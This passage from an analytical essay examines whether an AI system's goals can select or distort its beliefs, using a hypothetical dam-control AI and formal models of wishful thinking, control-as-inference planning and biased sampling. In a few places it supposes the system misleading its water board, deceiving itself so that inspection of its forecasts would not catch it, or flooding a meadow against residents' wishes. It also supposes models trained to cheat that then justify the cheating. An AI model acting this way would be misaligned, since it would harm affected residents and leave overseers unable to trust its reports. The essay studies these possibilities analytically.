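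Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, point out an awkward feature of the model. Weighing the pleasure of each possible belief against the mistakes it would cause requires the true probabilities, which the agent does not use when it acts. Brunnermeier and Parker deal with this by fixing the beliefs once, before the agent makes any decisions. One interpretation is that parents choose beliefs for their children. In an AI system, the developers or the training process could choose the beliefs, and the system itself might then never have had the accurate belief.

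### A formula for wishful thinking

Caplin and Leahy's own agent chooses its beliefs as it goes along. It maximises

expected desirability − (1/θ) × distance from the evidence,

where it calculates the expected desirability from the belief it has chosen. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It makes a belief more costly the more clearly experience would contradict it. The number θ is how easily the agent can manipulate its own beliefs. At θ = 0 it cannot do so at all, and as θ grows without limit it can believe almost anything that isn't impossible. The best belief is then

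chosen probability of a state ∝ probability given the evidence × exp(θ × desirability of the state),

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

When there are only two states, the formula multiplies the odds of the more desirable one by exp(θ × the difference in desirability). Suppose the dam system's file on the meadow is less one-sided than before, and a disinterested reader would put the chance that the residents accept the flooding at 0.3. The odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Let acceptance have desirability 1 and refusal 0. At θ = 1, the formula multiplies the odds by 2.72 to give 1.17, or a probability of about 0.54. At θ = 3, the multiplier is about 20 and the probability is about 0.90.

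The same multiplier makes little difference when the evidence is nearly conclusive. If the file supported a probability of only 0.01, the system would believe a little under 0.03 at θ = 1. The distortion at θ = 1 is greatest when the evidence supports a probability of about 0.38. Caplin and Leahy therefore expect wishful thinking about things that people rarely experience or find hard to value, such as retirement or a house. A plan to flood a meadow for the first time fits that description.

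In a second version of the model, the agent distorts its reading of each new piece of evidence. The dam system might decide that residents would have signed a petition against the plan even if they were going to accept it. It then updates its beliefs correctly from that reading, so it seems perfectly rational to itself. Two agents of this type can start with different opinions, see the same evidence and end up further apart. The dam system could discount a second petition in the same way as the first.

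An agent that enjoys hoping also has a reason to avoid learning the outcome. Good's theorem about free information does not apply to such an agent, because the theorem assumes that agents use information only to make decisions. After committing to a plan, Caplin and Leahy's agent prefers to learn the outcome late, because certainty would end its hope. Caplin and Leahy suggest that wishful thinkers may therefore choose to remain ignorant. Goals can thus lead an agent to learn less so that it can keep a distorted belief.

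### Payoffs that act like evidence

Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, derives essentially the same formula without assuming that the agent chooses its beliefs or benefits from them. He assumes a few conditions on how beliefs may depend on payoffs, for instance that adding the same amount to the payoff in every state leaves beliefs unchanged. He then proves that these conditions imply the formula, with a single coefficient in place of θ.

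The result has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, except that a state's payoff takes the place of evidence for that state. An optimist has the same beliefs as someone who thinks nature has arranged the world to suit them. An agent with a negative coefficient is a pessimist, and at −1 the dam system would put the chance of acceptance at about 0.14. Caplin and Leahy compare this pessimism with Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on robust decisions, in which an agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes to protect itself against errors in its model, so a pessimistic bias can be a sensible precaution.

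In Mayraz's model, what matters is the interest that an agent already has before it makes a choice. He cites a study of racegoers who became more confident in a horse after betting on it, although they had learned nothing new about the horse. (He also tested the idea in an experiment on price forecasts.)

Suppose the dam system has already begun to prepare the flooding and must decide whether to go ahead. The plan is worth +10 if the residents accept it and −10 if they resist, while cancelling is worth 0. Dividing the 20-point gap between acceptance and resistance by 20 puts desirability on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. The true probability of acceptance is 0.3, so the plan's expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the system should cancel. At θ = 1 it believes the probability is 0.54, expects about +0.8, and proceeds. The error is entirely in the belief, since proceeding is the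 best action given that belief.

Caplin and Leahy's agent would be more careful at θ = 1, because it knows that its choice will affect its beliefs and takes into account a penalty for distorting them. That penalty is 2.4 in the same units, more than the expected gain of 0.8, so the agent would not go ahead. At θ = 3 the expected gain is 7.9 and the penalty is 5.2, so this agent also goes ahead.

The models disagree about whether high stakes make beliefs more accurate. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, bias shrinks when mistakes become more costly. They cite the very accurate predictions of weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds. In Mayraz's model, the agent becomes more biased as the stakes rise because it cares more about the outcome, unless the stakes also lead it to gather better information. The table shows what happens to his version of the dam system if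 residents can impose a larger loss, and if they become less likely to accept the plan, with each unit of payoff affecting desirability as much as before.

| Chance of acceptance given the evidence | θ | Loss if residents resist | Chance the system believes | Value the system expects | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0.30 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.54 | +0.8 | −4 |
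| 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 0.90 | +7.9 | −4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 20 | 0.66 | −0.3 | −11 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 40 | 0.84 | +2.0 | −25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 | −1.9 | −6 |

Doubling the loss to 20 barely deters the system, but at 40 it proceeds again, because having more to lose makes it much more confident of acceptance. Making resistance more likely deters it more reliably (last row). Mayraz uses this mechanism to explain why harsher punishments seem to deter crime less than a greater chance of getting caught. If an AI system's beliefs worked like this, the threat of a ruinous blockade would not guarantee that it took the residents seriously.

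### Planning on the assumption of success

The same formula appears in *control as inference*, a popular way of designing AI planners that Levine (2018) reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. This approach replaces the question "what should I do?" with "if everything went well, what did I probably do?" It appeals to researchers because they already have many good methods for answering the second kind of question.

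The designer adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of the agent's model, standing for whether that step was optimal, and makes the probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward). The agent then assumes that every answer is "yes" and works out which actions were likely. Under this assumption, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is

probability ∝ probability under the real dynamics × exp(total reward),

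where the dynamics are the probabilities with which the world responds to each action. This is Caplin and Leahy's formula with θ = 1 and reward as desirability, although here nobody wanted a happier agent.

When an agent plans by assuming it will succeed, the assumption affects only which actions it picks, provided each action has only one possible result. If results depend on chance, the agent can also misjudge what its actions will cause, because it treats the probabilities given success as a forecast. Someone would make a similar mistake if they heard that a driver ran every red light in town and arrived unharmed, and concluded that running red lights empties the roads. They should infer instead that the roads were probably already empty.

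For the dam system the effect is drastic. With the original payoffs of +10 and −10, not divided by 20, the method gives flooding a value of

ln(0.3 × e¹⁰ + 0.7 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 8.8,

because the exponential of the good outcome swamps the other term. The true average is −4. If the only alternative is to cancel for a payoff of 0, the system floods the meadow with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Levine explains the error as an unrealistic assumption of control. The agent plans as though it could influence chance events as well as its own actions, and it uses that influence to make the bad outcomes of risky actions less likely.

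The standard correction is to hold the dynamics fixed at their true probabilities and infer only the actions. The value of flooding is then the ordinary average of its possible payoffs, −4. The system still chooses it about 2 per cent of the time because the method deliberately keeps some randomness in the agent's actions. The correction removes the goal's influence on the forecast but leaves the goal itself unchanged.

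### An optimistic model with a safeguard

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, let the agent's model be biased and adjust the reward to correct for it. Like Grimm and colleagues, they start from the fact that the most accurate world model need not produce the best policy. A policy may even steer the agent towards the few situations in which a generally good model is wrong. They therefore train the model and the policy towards a single objective.

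The resulting model is optimistic. In the ideal case,

modelled probability of a sequence of events ∝ true probability × total reward.

The formula applies only when rewards are positive. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 10 and a 90 per cent chance of a reward of 1. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 1 and 0.9, so the best model gives the large reward a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent. The action's true expected reward is 1.9, but an agent that trusted this model would expect about 5.7.

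The method prevents the overestimate by also changing the reward. In this one-step case, the *augmented reward* for each outcome is

ln(reward) + ln(true probability / modelled probability).

The second term penalizes outcomes that the model makes more likely than they are. The sum is ln(10 × 0.1/0.526) for the large reward and ln(1 × 0.9/0.474) for the small one. Both come to ln 1.9, the logarithm of the true expected reward, so the penalty cancels the effect of exaggerating the large reward's probability.

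With any other model, the augmented reward gives an underestimate. Multiplying each reward by its true probability and dividing by its modelled probability gives values that average 1.9 when weighted by the modelled probabilities. This holds for any model because the modelled probabilities cancel. The agent maximises the average of these values' logarithms, which cannot exceed ln 1.9 because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average. The table converts the average logarithm back to ordinary units.

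| Modelled chance of the large reward | Reward the model predicts | Estimate from the augmented reward | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | 1.9 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| 53% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 1.37 | 1.9 |

For longer sequences of events, Eysenbach and colleagues prove the formula for the optimistic model using a more complicated version of their objective. The simpler version they optimise is also a lower bound on the logarithm of the true return, but it may remain below that value even with the best model. In practice the agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it trains a classifier to tell real events from ones its model generated, and uses the classifier's output to estimate the penalty. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as possible.

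In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, random noise moved the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability, but its model came to predict that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. The agent still learned faster than a standard method that had a perfect model, and the researchers suspect that optimism helped it explore. In a simulated robotics task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

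On harder robotics tasks, the penalty discouraged the agent from trying unfamiliar things and worsened its performance, so the researchers removed it from the reward that trained the policy but kept the new way of training the model. The agent then matched or outperformed a leading method on most of the tasks, but the guarantee no longer applied without the penalty. The optimism did not necessarily inflate the agent's expectations, however. On a drawer-opening task, the agent estimated its future reward more accurately than a rival that trained its model for accuracy, perhaps because the rival's policy exploited errors in that model.

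This shows that an agent can behave usefully without having accurate beliefs. A developer who looked only at how quickly an agent reached its goal might prefer the one with the biased model. In the ideal case, however, the true probabilities can be recovered from the biased model. Dividing 53 per cent by 10 and 47 per cent by 1 and then rescaling gives back 10 and 90 per cent. If the dam system overestimated the residents' willingness in exactly this way, it or its developers could correct the forecast with one calculation, provided that they knew the size of the bias.

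### When distortion pays, and for which AI systems

In the economic models where the agent gains from distortion, holding the belief has to be rewarding in itself, though the reward need not be pleasure. A survey by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, which Caplin and Leahy cite, also covers beliefs that are useful because they help people overcome self-control problems, commit themselves or send a signal to others. For example, someone who overestimates his chances may keep working when someone with an accurate estimate would give up.

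A system whose goal is to generate electricity gets no such reward from expecting a lot of electricity, because its goal concerns what the turbines actually produce. If it expects the residents to accept the flooding and they block the road, it has failed by its own standard. A capable system with this kind of goal would have reason to remove the distortion if it could detect it, since a plan that looks worth +0.8 but is really worth −4 wastes electricity.

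Developers can create the missing reward by accident. Suppose they score the dam system on its own forecast of next year's output because the actual output isn't known yet. The system can then improve its score by becoming more optimistic about the residents. The same happens if developers use an optimistic world model to calculate the reward and leave out the correction. Training that rewards what a model says may have a similar effect, although it might change only the model's assertions, not its beliefs.

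The social uses of false belief matter less for a system that can lie. A human negotiator may be more convincing if he sincerely believes that the other side will give in. The dam system can mislead the water board while keeping an accurate forecast for itself. It would have more reason to deceive itself if the board could inspect its internal forecasts, because the board would detect a lie but not a sincere error.

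A rewarded belief will not drift far from the truth if mistakes have serious consequences and are soon discovered. A program that misjudges a chess position loses the game, and its developers can have it play another million. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that the successes of learning by trial and error still rely on accurate simulators. Such systems have done best where the real world or a close simulation of it often corrects them. A town's reaction to losing its meadow is much harder to simulate, and the system will see it only once. By the time that reaction proves the system wrong, the meadow will be flooded and the developers may already have rewarded the system for its plan.

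The power of the people affected matters here, as it did for what the system learns. Mistaken optimism about the residents harms the system's goal if they can stop the turbines within a day, but not if they can only grieve. When they are powerless, though, the system may have no motive for optimism either. An agent that wants only electricity has no preference about what powerless residents would think of the flooding after a year's reflection, so both answers are equally desirable and the formula does not change its belief. Distortion is most likely when one answer is much better for the goal but acting on a mistake does the goal little harm, or harms it only after the rewards have arrived.

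If Mayraz's account applied to AI systems, an interest in the outcome and some uncertainty would be enough to bias their beliefs, even if errors had large and immediate consequences. But his model describes the form of a bias that people seem to have, and it gives no reason why a machine should have it. In an AI system, a coefficient above zero would need a source, such as a planning method that assumes success or a habit picked up from human writing.

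Greater capability would help in one way, because a more capable system can collect more evidence, which leaves less room for wishful thinking. Suppose the dam system interviews the residents and the odds of acceptance fall from 3:7 to 3:70. An unbiased system would now put the chance of acceptance at about 0.04. At θ = 1, the biased system would put it at about 0.10 and cancel the plan. This works only if the system gathers the evidence and reads it fairly, which the agent in Caplin and Leahy's second version does not do.

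None of these models refutes the possibility reading, because each has a setting, such as θ = 0 or no pleasure in anticipation, at which beliefs follow the evidence whatever the goal. An indifferent agent can therefore still have accurate beliefs. For the expectation reading, the danger comes mainly from how developers calculate rewards and how soon they correct mistakes.

Caring about the residents wouldn't protect a system from distortion either. Suppose the dam system wanted the residents to be happy with the new reservoir for their own sake. Acceptance would again have desirability 1 and refusal 0, and at θ = 1 the system would again raise its estimate of the chance of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.54. It might even be more biased than a system that wanted only electricity, because it would have another reason to hope that the residents didn't mind.

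## Cases between choosing facts and distorting them

It is sometimes unclear whether an agent's goals have selected its knowledge or distorted it. An agent may choose what to observe and end up with a false belief that its goals did not favour, or it may believe only truths and still have a misleading picture. Some critics doubt that beliefs and goals are separate.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose the dam system is testing whether meetings with the residents' association are worthwhile. A good meeting gains it 1 unit of electricity and a bad one loses it 1 unit. The two are equally likely, so the true average is 0. If the first meeting goes badly, the system stops, and if it goes well, the system holds one more. Either way, it uses the average of its results as its estimate.

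Half the time the first meeting goes badly and the estimate is −1. A quarter of the time both meetings go well and the estimate is +1. In the remaining quarter, the first meeting goes well and the second goes badly, so the estimate is 0. The mean estimate is therefore −0.25, although the system recorded every meeting correctly. This happens because a bad first meeting is the system's entire record, while a good first meeting is averaged with a second. If a thousand such systems pooled their meetings, about 1,500 in total, the average would be close to 0.

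Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

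The dam system became too pessimistic about meetings because its goal determined when it stopped looking and its method of averaging didn't account for that. Its belief that meetings are a waste of time fits neither definition. The belief is false, so it isn't goal-selective knowledge, and the system gains nothing from holding it, so it isn't goal-distorted belief.

This happens even if the learner doesn't give up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the average is too low whenever better early results lead to a larger sample. In one of his examples, a learner observes two payoffs from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then observes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if their average is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with an average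 below zero.

He also proves the reverse, that the average is too high if worse early results lead to a larger sample. A dam system with the goal of avoiding blockades might investigate further whenever the residents seemed hostile and stop as soon as they seemed content, much as people sometimes stop searching once they like the answer. With the payoffs above, a system that stops after a good first meeting and holds another after a bad one has a mean estimate of +0.25, which could look just like wishful thinking from outside.

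Sampling also leads to bias when an agent chooses among several options. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the recorded averages are too low in expectation if two conditions hold. Better results from an option must never make the agent less likely to choose it again, and the results of an option it passes over must not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the average is unbiased only for options whose results don't affect how often the agent tries them. Thompson sampling and other common trial-and-error methods meet both conditions.

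Suppose two medical treatments each work half the time. A doctor tries each once, then gives the third patient whichever did better, with a fixed rule for ties. Nie and colleagues' formula gives an expected recorded success rate of about 44 per cent for each treatment.

### Why a Bayesian mostly escapes

Suppose the dam system starts by treating every possible frequency of good meetings, from never to always, as equally likely. Suppose also that this prior is correct, meaning that the frequencies are spread evenly across the towns where such a system might operate. If its first meeting goes badly, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the next will go well is one third, so the system expects a payoff of −0.33. If its first two meetings go well, the chance is three quarters and the expected payoff is +0.5.

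| Results | Plain average | Bayesian estimate | Probability in a town where the true average is 0 | Probability across all towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, then stop | −1 | −0.33 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good, good | +1 | +0.50 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Good, bad | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Across all towns, the Bayesian estimates average exactly 0, the true average payoff, while the plain averages come to −0.17. Denrell's proof is that if a Bayesian could predict that the next meeting would lower its estimate on average, it should have lowered the estimate already. The expected change is therefore zero whether or not the meeting takes place, so no rule for when to stop can introduce a bias.

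This result is about the average over towns. In a town where meetings are worth exactly 0, the Bayesian estimate is still slightly too low on average, at −0.04. Half of the systems end up with estimates below zero and only a third above it, but the low estimates are closer to zero than the high ones. Denrell shows that this happens generally when payoffs and priors are bell-shaped and better early results lead to larger samples.

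A Bayesian with the wrong prior has less protection. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) simulated an agent that used Thompson sampling to choose a helper from one of four groups in each of 40 rounds. Members of every group helped 90 per cent of the time, but the agent started with the even prior from the example above, so it expected 50 per cent from each. It tended to settle on one group, whose helpfulness it estimated well, and to rate the others lower because it had hardly tried them. An agent that chose groups at random made more accurate estimates. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in two online experiments with 2,404 people.

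The simulated agent's belief about a group it has never tried is still spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so it is ignorant about that group rather than mistaken. The ignorance turns into a stereotype when the agent, or someone who reads its output, remembers the average of 50 per cent but forgets how uncertain it was. The dam system would be likely to make this mistake about the residents it rarely deals with.

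Someone else's goal can also bias what an agent believes. Nie and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants to estimate the effects of several treatments but has to use data from a drug company that was looking for the best one. The dam system might inherit records from a manager who stopped visiting streets where people had shouted at him. A capable system could correct for the bias if it knew how he chose his visits. Nie and colleagues propose a statistical correction of this kind and compare it with setting aside independent data.

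Other people can also supply the missing observations. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, points out that friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise avoid. A court that orders the dam system back into talks would do the same.

Goal-driven sampling can make a system's beliefs less accurate, but the risk is smaller if the system keeps track of its uncertainty and how it got its data. We can still distinguish selection from distortion by asking whether a goal affected which observations the system made or how it interpreted them.

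### True findings, misleading picture

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that values have a legitimate role in science as long as they don't settle the answers in advance. Researchers can't study everything, so they need some idea of what matters to choose their questions and methods. But they must not design a study that could only confirm what they hoped to find.

Her main case, in a 2004 paper, is research on divorce. Researchers who see divorce as a loss tend to ask what harm it does, while those who see it as a change that can go well or badly also ask what people gained. Researchers who ask only about harm may be right about every harm they report and still misrepresent divorce.

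Suppose the dam system asks each of 60 households how much compensation it would accept for the meadow. Forty-five name a figure, none above 15,000 euros, and the system records every figure correctly. The other fifteen leave the form blank because they wouldn't give up the meadow at any price. If the system treats the 45 answers as representative, it will predict that 15,000 euros per household would buy everyone's consent, but a quarter of the households would still refuse.

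The system asked about price because its plan needed a price, so this began as selection. It is also distortion if the system ignored the blank forms because they counted against the plan, but not if it just had no way to record a refusal. A second survey in which blank forms would help the plan could test this, for instance one that asks households to list their objections. If the system starts counting blanks as consent there, its goal is affecting how it interprets the replies as well as what it asks.

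Which truths make up a fair picture of people depends partly on what the picture is for, but a partial picture leads to false predictions only if the agent treats it as complete. The dam system could know everything about the residents' finances and nothing about their friendships, and also know that it has this gap. Anderson's point therefore doesn't show that an indifferent system will always misrepresent people by leaving out what matters most to them. The omission mainly limits how much the system knows about them.

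### Perception tuned to payoffs

Evolution might have tuned an animal's senses to what is useful rather than to what is true. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, defend this idea with a theorem about organisms that compete for territory. Each organism receives a signal from every available territory and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible state of the territory is. An organism with the "truth" strategy judges a territory by the payoff of its single most probable state. An organism with the "fitness-only" strategy calculates the average payoff over all the possible states. Prakash and colleagues conclude that natural selection favours the fitness-only strategy.

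Suppose one territory has a 40 per cent chance of having the ideal amount of water, which is worth 10 points. It also has a 30 per cent chance of drought and a 30 per cent chance of flood, both worth 0. A second territory is certain to be worth 6. An organism with the truth strategy assumes that the first territory is ideal, values it at 10 and chooses it, but gets 4 points on average. An organism with the fitness-only strategy chooses the second territory and gets 6.

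Both organisms have the same accurate probabilities, but the one with the truth strategy ignores all except the largest. An ordinary decision-maker who held accurate beliefs and maximised expected payoff would count as fitness-only. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is a mistake, which is much weaker than showing that accurate beliefs are a handicap.

A more serious challenge concerns which differences an organism's senses register. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Fresh water and very salty water are equally bad for the eggs, so a frog that cared only about hatching them would not need to tell the two apart. Simulations by supporters of the *interface theory of perception* had favoured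 senses that ignore such differences. According to this theory, perception works like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits underneath.

The frog's perception resembles the value-equivalent models described earlier, which ignore differences that never affect the agent's calculations. It leaves out saltiness, but it isn't necessarily wrong, since "bad for eggs" is true of both kinds of water.

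Berke and colleagues reply that animals have many goals. Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. In the table, 1 means a pool is good for a purpose and 0 means it is not.

| Water | For laying eggs | For finding larvae | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderately salty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frog now has to distinguish all three. If evolution tuned its senses to the average of its goals, fresh and moderately salty water would seem the same, and the frog would lay some of its eggs where they couldn't hatch. Berke and colleagues point out that what matters to an animal is how useful something is when it acts, which it can't tell from the average.

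Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. In such simulations, agents start with random perceptual systems, the more successful agents reproduce, and small mutations introduce new variants. As they increased the number of independent goals, the difference between a useful perceptual system and an accurate one disappeared.

The argument also requires perception to be inflexible. A stick looks much the same whether someone wants to burn it or fight with it, so a single perceptual system has to serve both purposes. If the frog could grow new eyes for each task, it could have one pair specialised for eggs and another for larvae. An AI system that builds a separate forecasting model for each job could specialise in the same way. A system that uses one model of the residents for scheduling, negotiation and customer service would be under more pressure to make it accurate, as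 long as those jobs depend on different facts about the residents.

Tuning perception to payoffs therefore mainly threatens coverage, and the threat shrinks as an agent's goals become more varied. Some supporters of the interface theory make the much bolder claim that even space and time may have little basis in reality. If so, the dam system's beliefs about its turbines would be as doubtful as its beliefs about the residents, so there would be no special reason to doubt that it could know what people value.

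### Trading probability for utility

The distinction between selection and distortion assumes that beliefs and goals are separate. In *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), the AI company Conjecture suggests that people's values, beliefs and ways of deciding are entangled from the start, and that people have to work to separate them. It offers this as an alternative to the usual explanation of why political values stop someone from accepting evidence, which is that a bias has interfered with an otherwise rational process. Conjecture argues from everyday examples, without data. It also assumes that people can sometimes separate their beliefs from their values, in which case the distinction would be real but take effort to achieve.

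There is a more precise version of the problem. An agent that maximises expected utility weights each payoff by its probability, so only the products of the two affect its choice. One can therefore double the probability of a state, halve every payoff in that state and leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was. (If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, rescaling them changes all the totals by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same.)

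Suppose one dam system puts the chance that the residents accept the flooding at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.6. The second system's payoffs are half as large if the residents accept and 1.75 times as large if they refuse, because 0.7 divided by 0.4 is 1.75.

| Plan | Accurate system: payoff if residents accept / refuse | Optimistic system: payoff if residents accept / refuse | Expected value for both |
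|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the whole meadow | +10 / −10 | +5 / −17.5 | −4 |
| Flood a corner of it | +6 / −2 | +3 / −3.5 | +0.4 |
| Cancel | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Both systems flood a corner of the meadow. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether a system had accurate beliefs about the residents or was too optimistic about them but had more to lose from a conflict. Eysenbach and colleagues' planner similarly depends on adjusted rewards cancelling out exaggerated probabilities.

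More choices of the same kind wouldn't help the observer tell the systems apart. Suppose someone offers each system a ticket that pays 1 unit of electricity if the residents accept. The accurate system values it at 0.3. The optimistic system thinks the ticket is twice as likely to win but values the prize half as much, so it also values the ticket at 0.3. New evidence wouldn't help either. If both systems learn something that is twice as likely when the residents will accept as when they will refuse, both double their odds of acceptance, and their rankings of the plans still match.

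Independent knowledge of the goal could show which description is correct. On one description, the optimistic system values the same unit of electricity 3.5 times as much when the residents refuse as when they accept, which would be a strange goal for a system designed to maximise output. If its developers wrote the goal into the program and know that it counts every unit equally, they can rule out this description. They have less evidence about the goal when it emerges from training.

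Developers could also give the system a new goal while leaving its forecasts alone. Suppose they tell it to predict the residents' decision and score it 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it adopts that goal, it will answer "refuse" if its forecasts are accurate and "accept" if they are optimistic. The test fails if the system still pursues its old goal and seeks a high score only as a way to produce electricity. Researchers might then look inside the system for a quantity that changes with the evidence and is used in many tasks. Such a quantity would be a good candidate for a belief, especially if it stayed the same when the developers changed what the system was rewarded for.

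The trade between probability and utility therefore casts doubt on the distinction only when all the evidence comes from choices. The possibility reading still holds, because someone could build a planner that stores its forecasts separately from its payoffs. Showing that an existing system knows and doesn't care will require more than a record of what it did.

### Do goals change as intelligence grows?

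Supporters of the *obliqueness thesis* use the trade between probability and utility in a broader argument. They reject both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, *diagonality*, that goals converge as intelligence increases. They think that agents contain parts that are neither pure beliefs nor pure goals, and that greater intelligence changes these parts without making them all alike.

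They argue that beliefs obviously depend on intelligence, so if one can move content from an agent's beliefs into its goals, the goals probably depend on intelligence too. This is one of their weaker arguments. The table shows that an observer can describe the same choices in two ways, but not that the agent's own goals change when it learns something. A system that stores its payoffs separately from its forecasts can revise the forecasts without changing the payoffs.

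A better argument is that learning can reveal ambiguity in the concepts an agent uses to express its goals. Suppose the dam system starts with the goal of "power output" and later learns about batteries, transmission losses and faulty meters. It then has to decide whether stored electricity counts, and whether output means the power leaving the turbines or the power reaching customers. Learning has forced it to make its goal more specific, and the original goal may not determine how.

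The supporters' most technical example is *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which computer programs bet. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. The algorithm's probability for such a statement resembles a goal because it may settle almost anywhere, but it also shifts as the algorithm reasons, as a belief does. These statements are hard to identify in advance, so there is no simple way to sort the algorithm's contents into beliefs and goals.

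These examples seriously challenge the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal needs no complication beyond what the goal itself requires. They are a much weaker challenge to the knowing-without-caring claim. If intelligence changes goals without making them converge, a system could become much more intelligent and revise its idea of electricity several times without ever starting to care about the meadow.

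### Goals and beliefs under selection

In 2026 another critic of orthogonality argued that goals and beliefs evolve together because the same selection process shapes both. The critic distinguishes an agent's *revealed goal*, the result that selection has favoured, from its *internal goals*, which the agent itself represents. An animal's revealed goal is to spread its genes, but its internal goals are food, warmth and company.

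An agent's internal goals depend on its world model. A worm with 302 neurons may avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Superintelligence wouldn't remove this limit completely, since an agent is always smaller than the world it belongs to and some concepts will be too large for it. Goals also influence world models, because selection favours models that can represent useful internal goals. The critic finds this encouraging because, if only some combinations of goals and beliefs can come out of training, developers have fewer kinds of agent to worry about.

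One reply is that the worm refutes only a naive version of orthogonality. Yudkowsky's strong form already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute, and it seems fair to extend that to goals that are hard to represent. The worm is also a poor guide to systems that know what people value. A system that can forecast which households will refuse any price has the concepts it would need to care about those households, so if it doesn't care, a lack of concepts can't be the reason.

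Another reply is that language models may not need beliefs that fit their goals. Human ideologies may help people coordinate, or hide their interests even from themselves. A language model can imitate almost any speaker, so it could learn whatever behaviour training rewards and justify it in whichever way is convenient. If training had taught a model to cheat on its tasks, it might justify the cheating like a security consultant on one occasion and like an over-literal genie on another. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. If it is right, the pressure to find a justification would affect the model's assertions more than its beliefs.

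A friendlier response is to accept that selection matters and ask what it favours in a particular environment. In a world of only repeated exchanges between the same partners, for example, selection might reliably produce cooperative agents. This is the most useful form of the argument because it bears directly on the expectation reading, but it doesn't show that knowledge and caring will generally develop together. Developers who select dam systems only for their electricity output will favour systems that know about residents who can block the road, but they will favour systems that care about those residents only if caring leads to more electricity than indifference.

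## Arguments that only those who care can know what people value

In the formal models, an indifferent agent lacks knowledge of what people value only when that knowledge isn't worth the resources needed to get it. Rewarding the agent for correct answers could close this gap. Arguments by the moral philosophers Iris Murdoch and John McDowell suggest that a gap would remain however large the reward. Murdoch and McDowell were writing about people, but if the gap includes facts about what people value, the knowing-without-caring claim may fail even on the possibility reading.

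### Looking at someone again

Murdoch thought that being good largely meant seeing other people clearly. Mockingbird's *Iris Murdoch and the Freedom of Attention* retells her best-known example, in which a woman called M feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D, whom she considers good-hearted but unpolished and undignified. M hides her hostility and always behaves well towards D. In time she suspects that she is being snobbish, so she makes herself look at D again, carefully and fairly. D has not changed, but M now finds her spontaneous rather than undignified.

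In the argument behind the example, people's fears and wishes distort how they see one another, and correcting this takes patient attention to the other person. Only love, or something close to it, sustains this attention when nothing else requires it, so someone who doesn't care about D will keep seeing her wrongly.

The claim about what keeps people paying attention concerns what an agent chooses to learn. M treats D the same before and after her view of D improves, so the better view didn't help her decide how to act. An agent that wanted only to behave correctly would never have looked again. The claim about fears and wishes is about biased beliefs, and it assumes that the observer has something at stake, such as M's wish that her son had married someone grander. The dam system has no such wish. Its interest in electricity could bias its view of residents who stand in its way, but where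 the residents make no difference to output, it has no such bias for love to correct.

The example also doesn't show that an uncaring person who did look would fail. A biographer who disliked D, but whose publisher paid well for an accurate portrait, might notice the same spontaneity. Murdoch could reply that he would still miss something, since M tries "not just to see D accurately, but to see her justly or lovingly". That wording seems to allow for accuracy without love, although Murdoch usually ties the two more closely together. (Affection can also blur a person's sight, as it does with doting parents. Murdoch would call doting a fantasy, but a critic may suspect her of counting as love only the affection that sees well.)

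M and the biographer might agree about everything D does and still disagree about whether to call it undignified or spontaneous. McDowell's argument is about words like these.

### Words that an outsider could not apply

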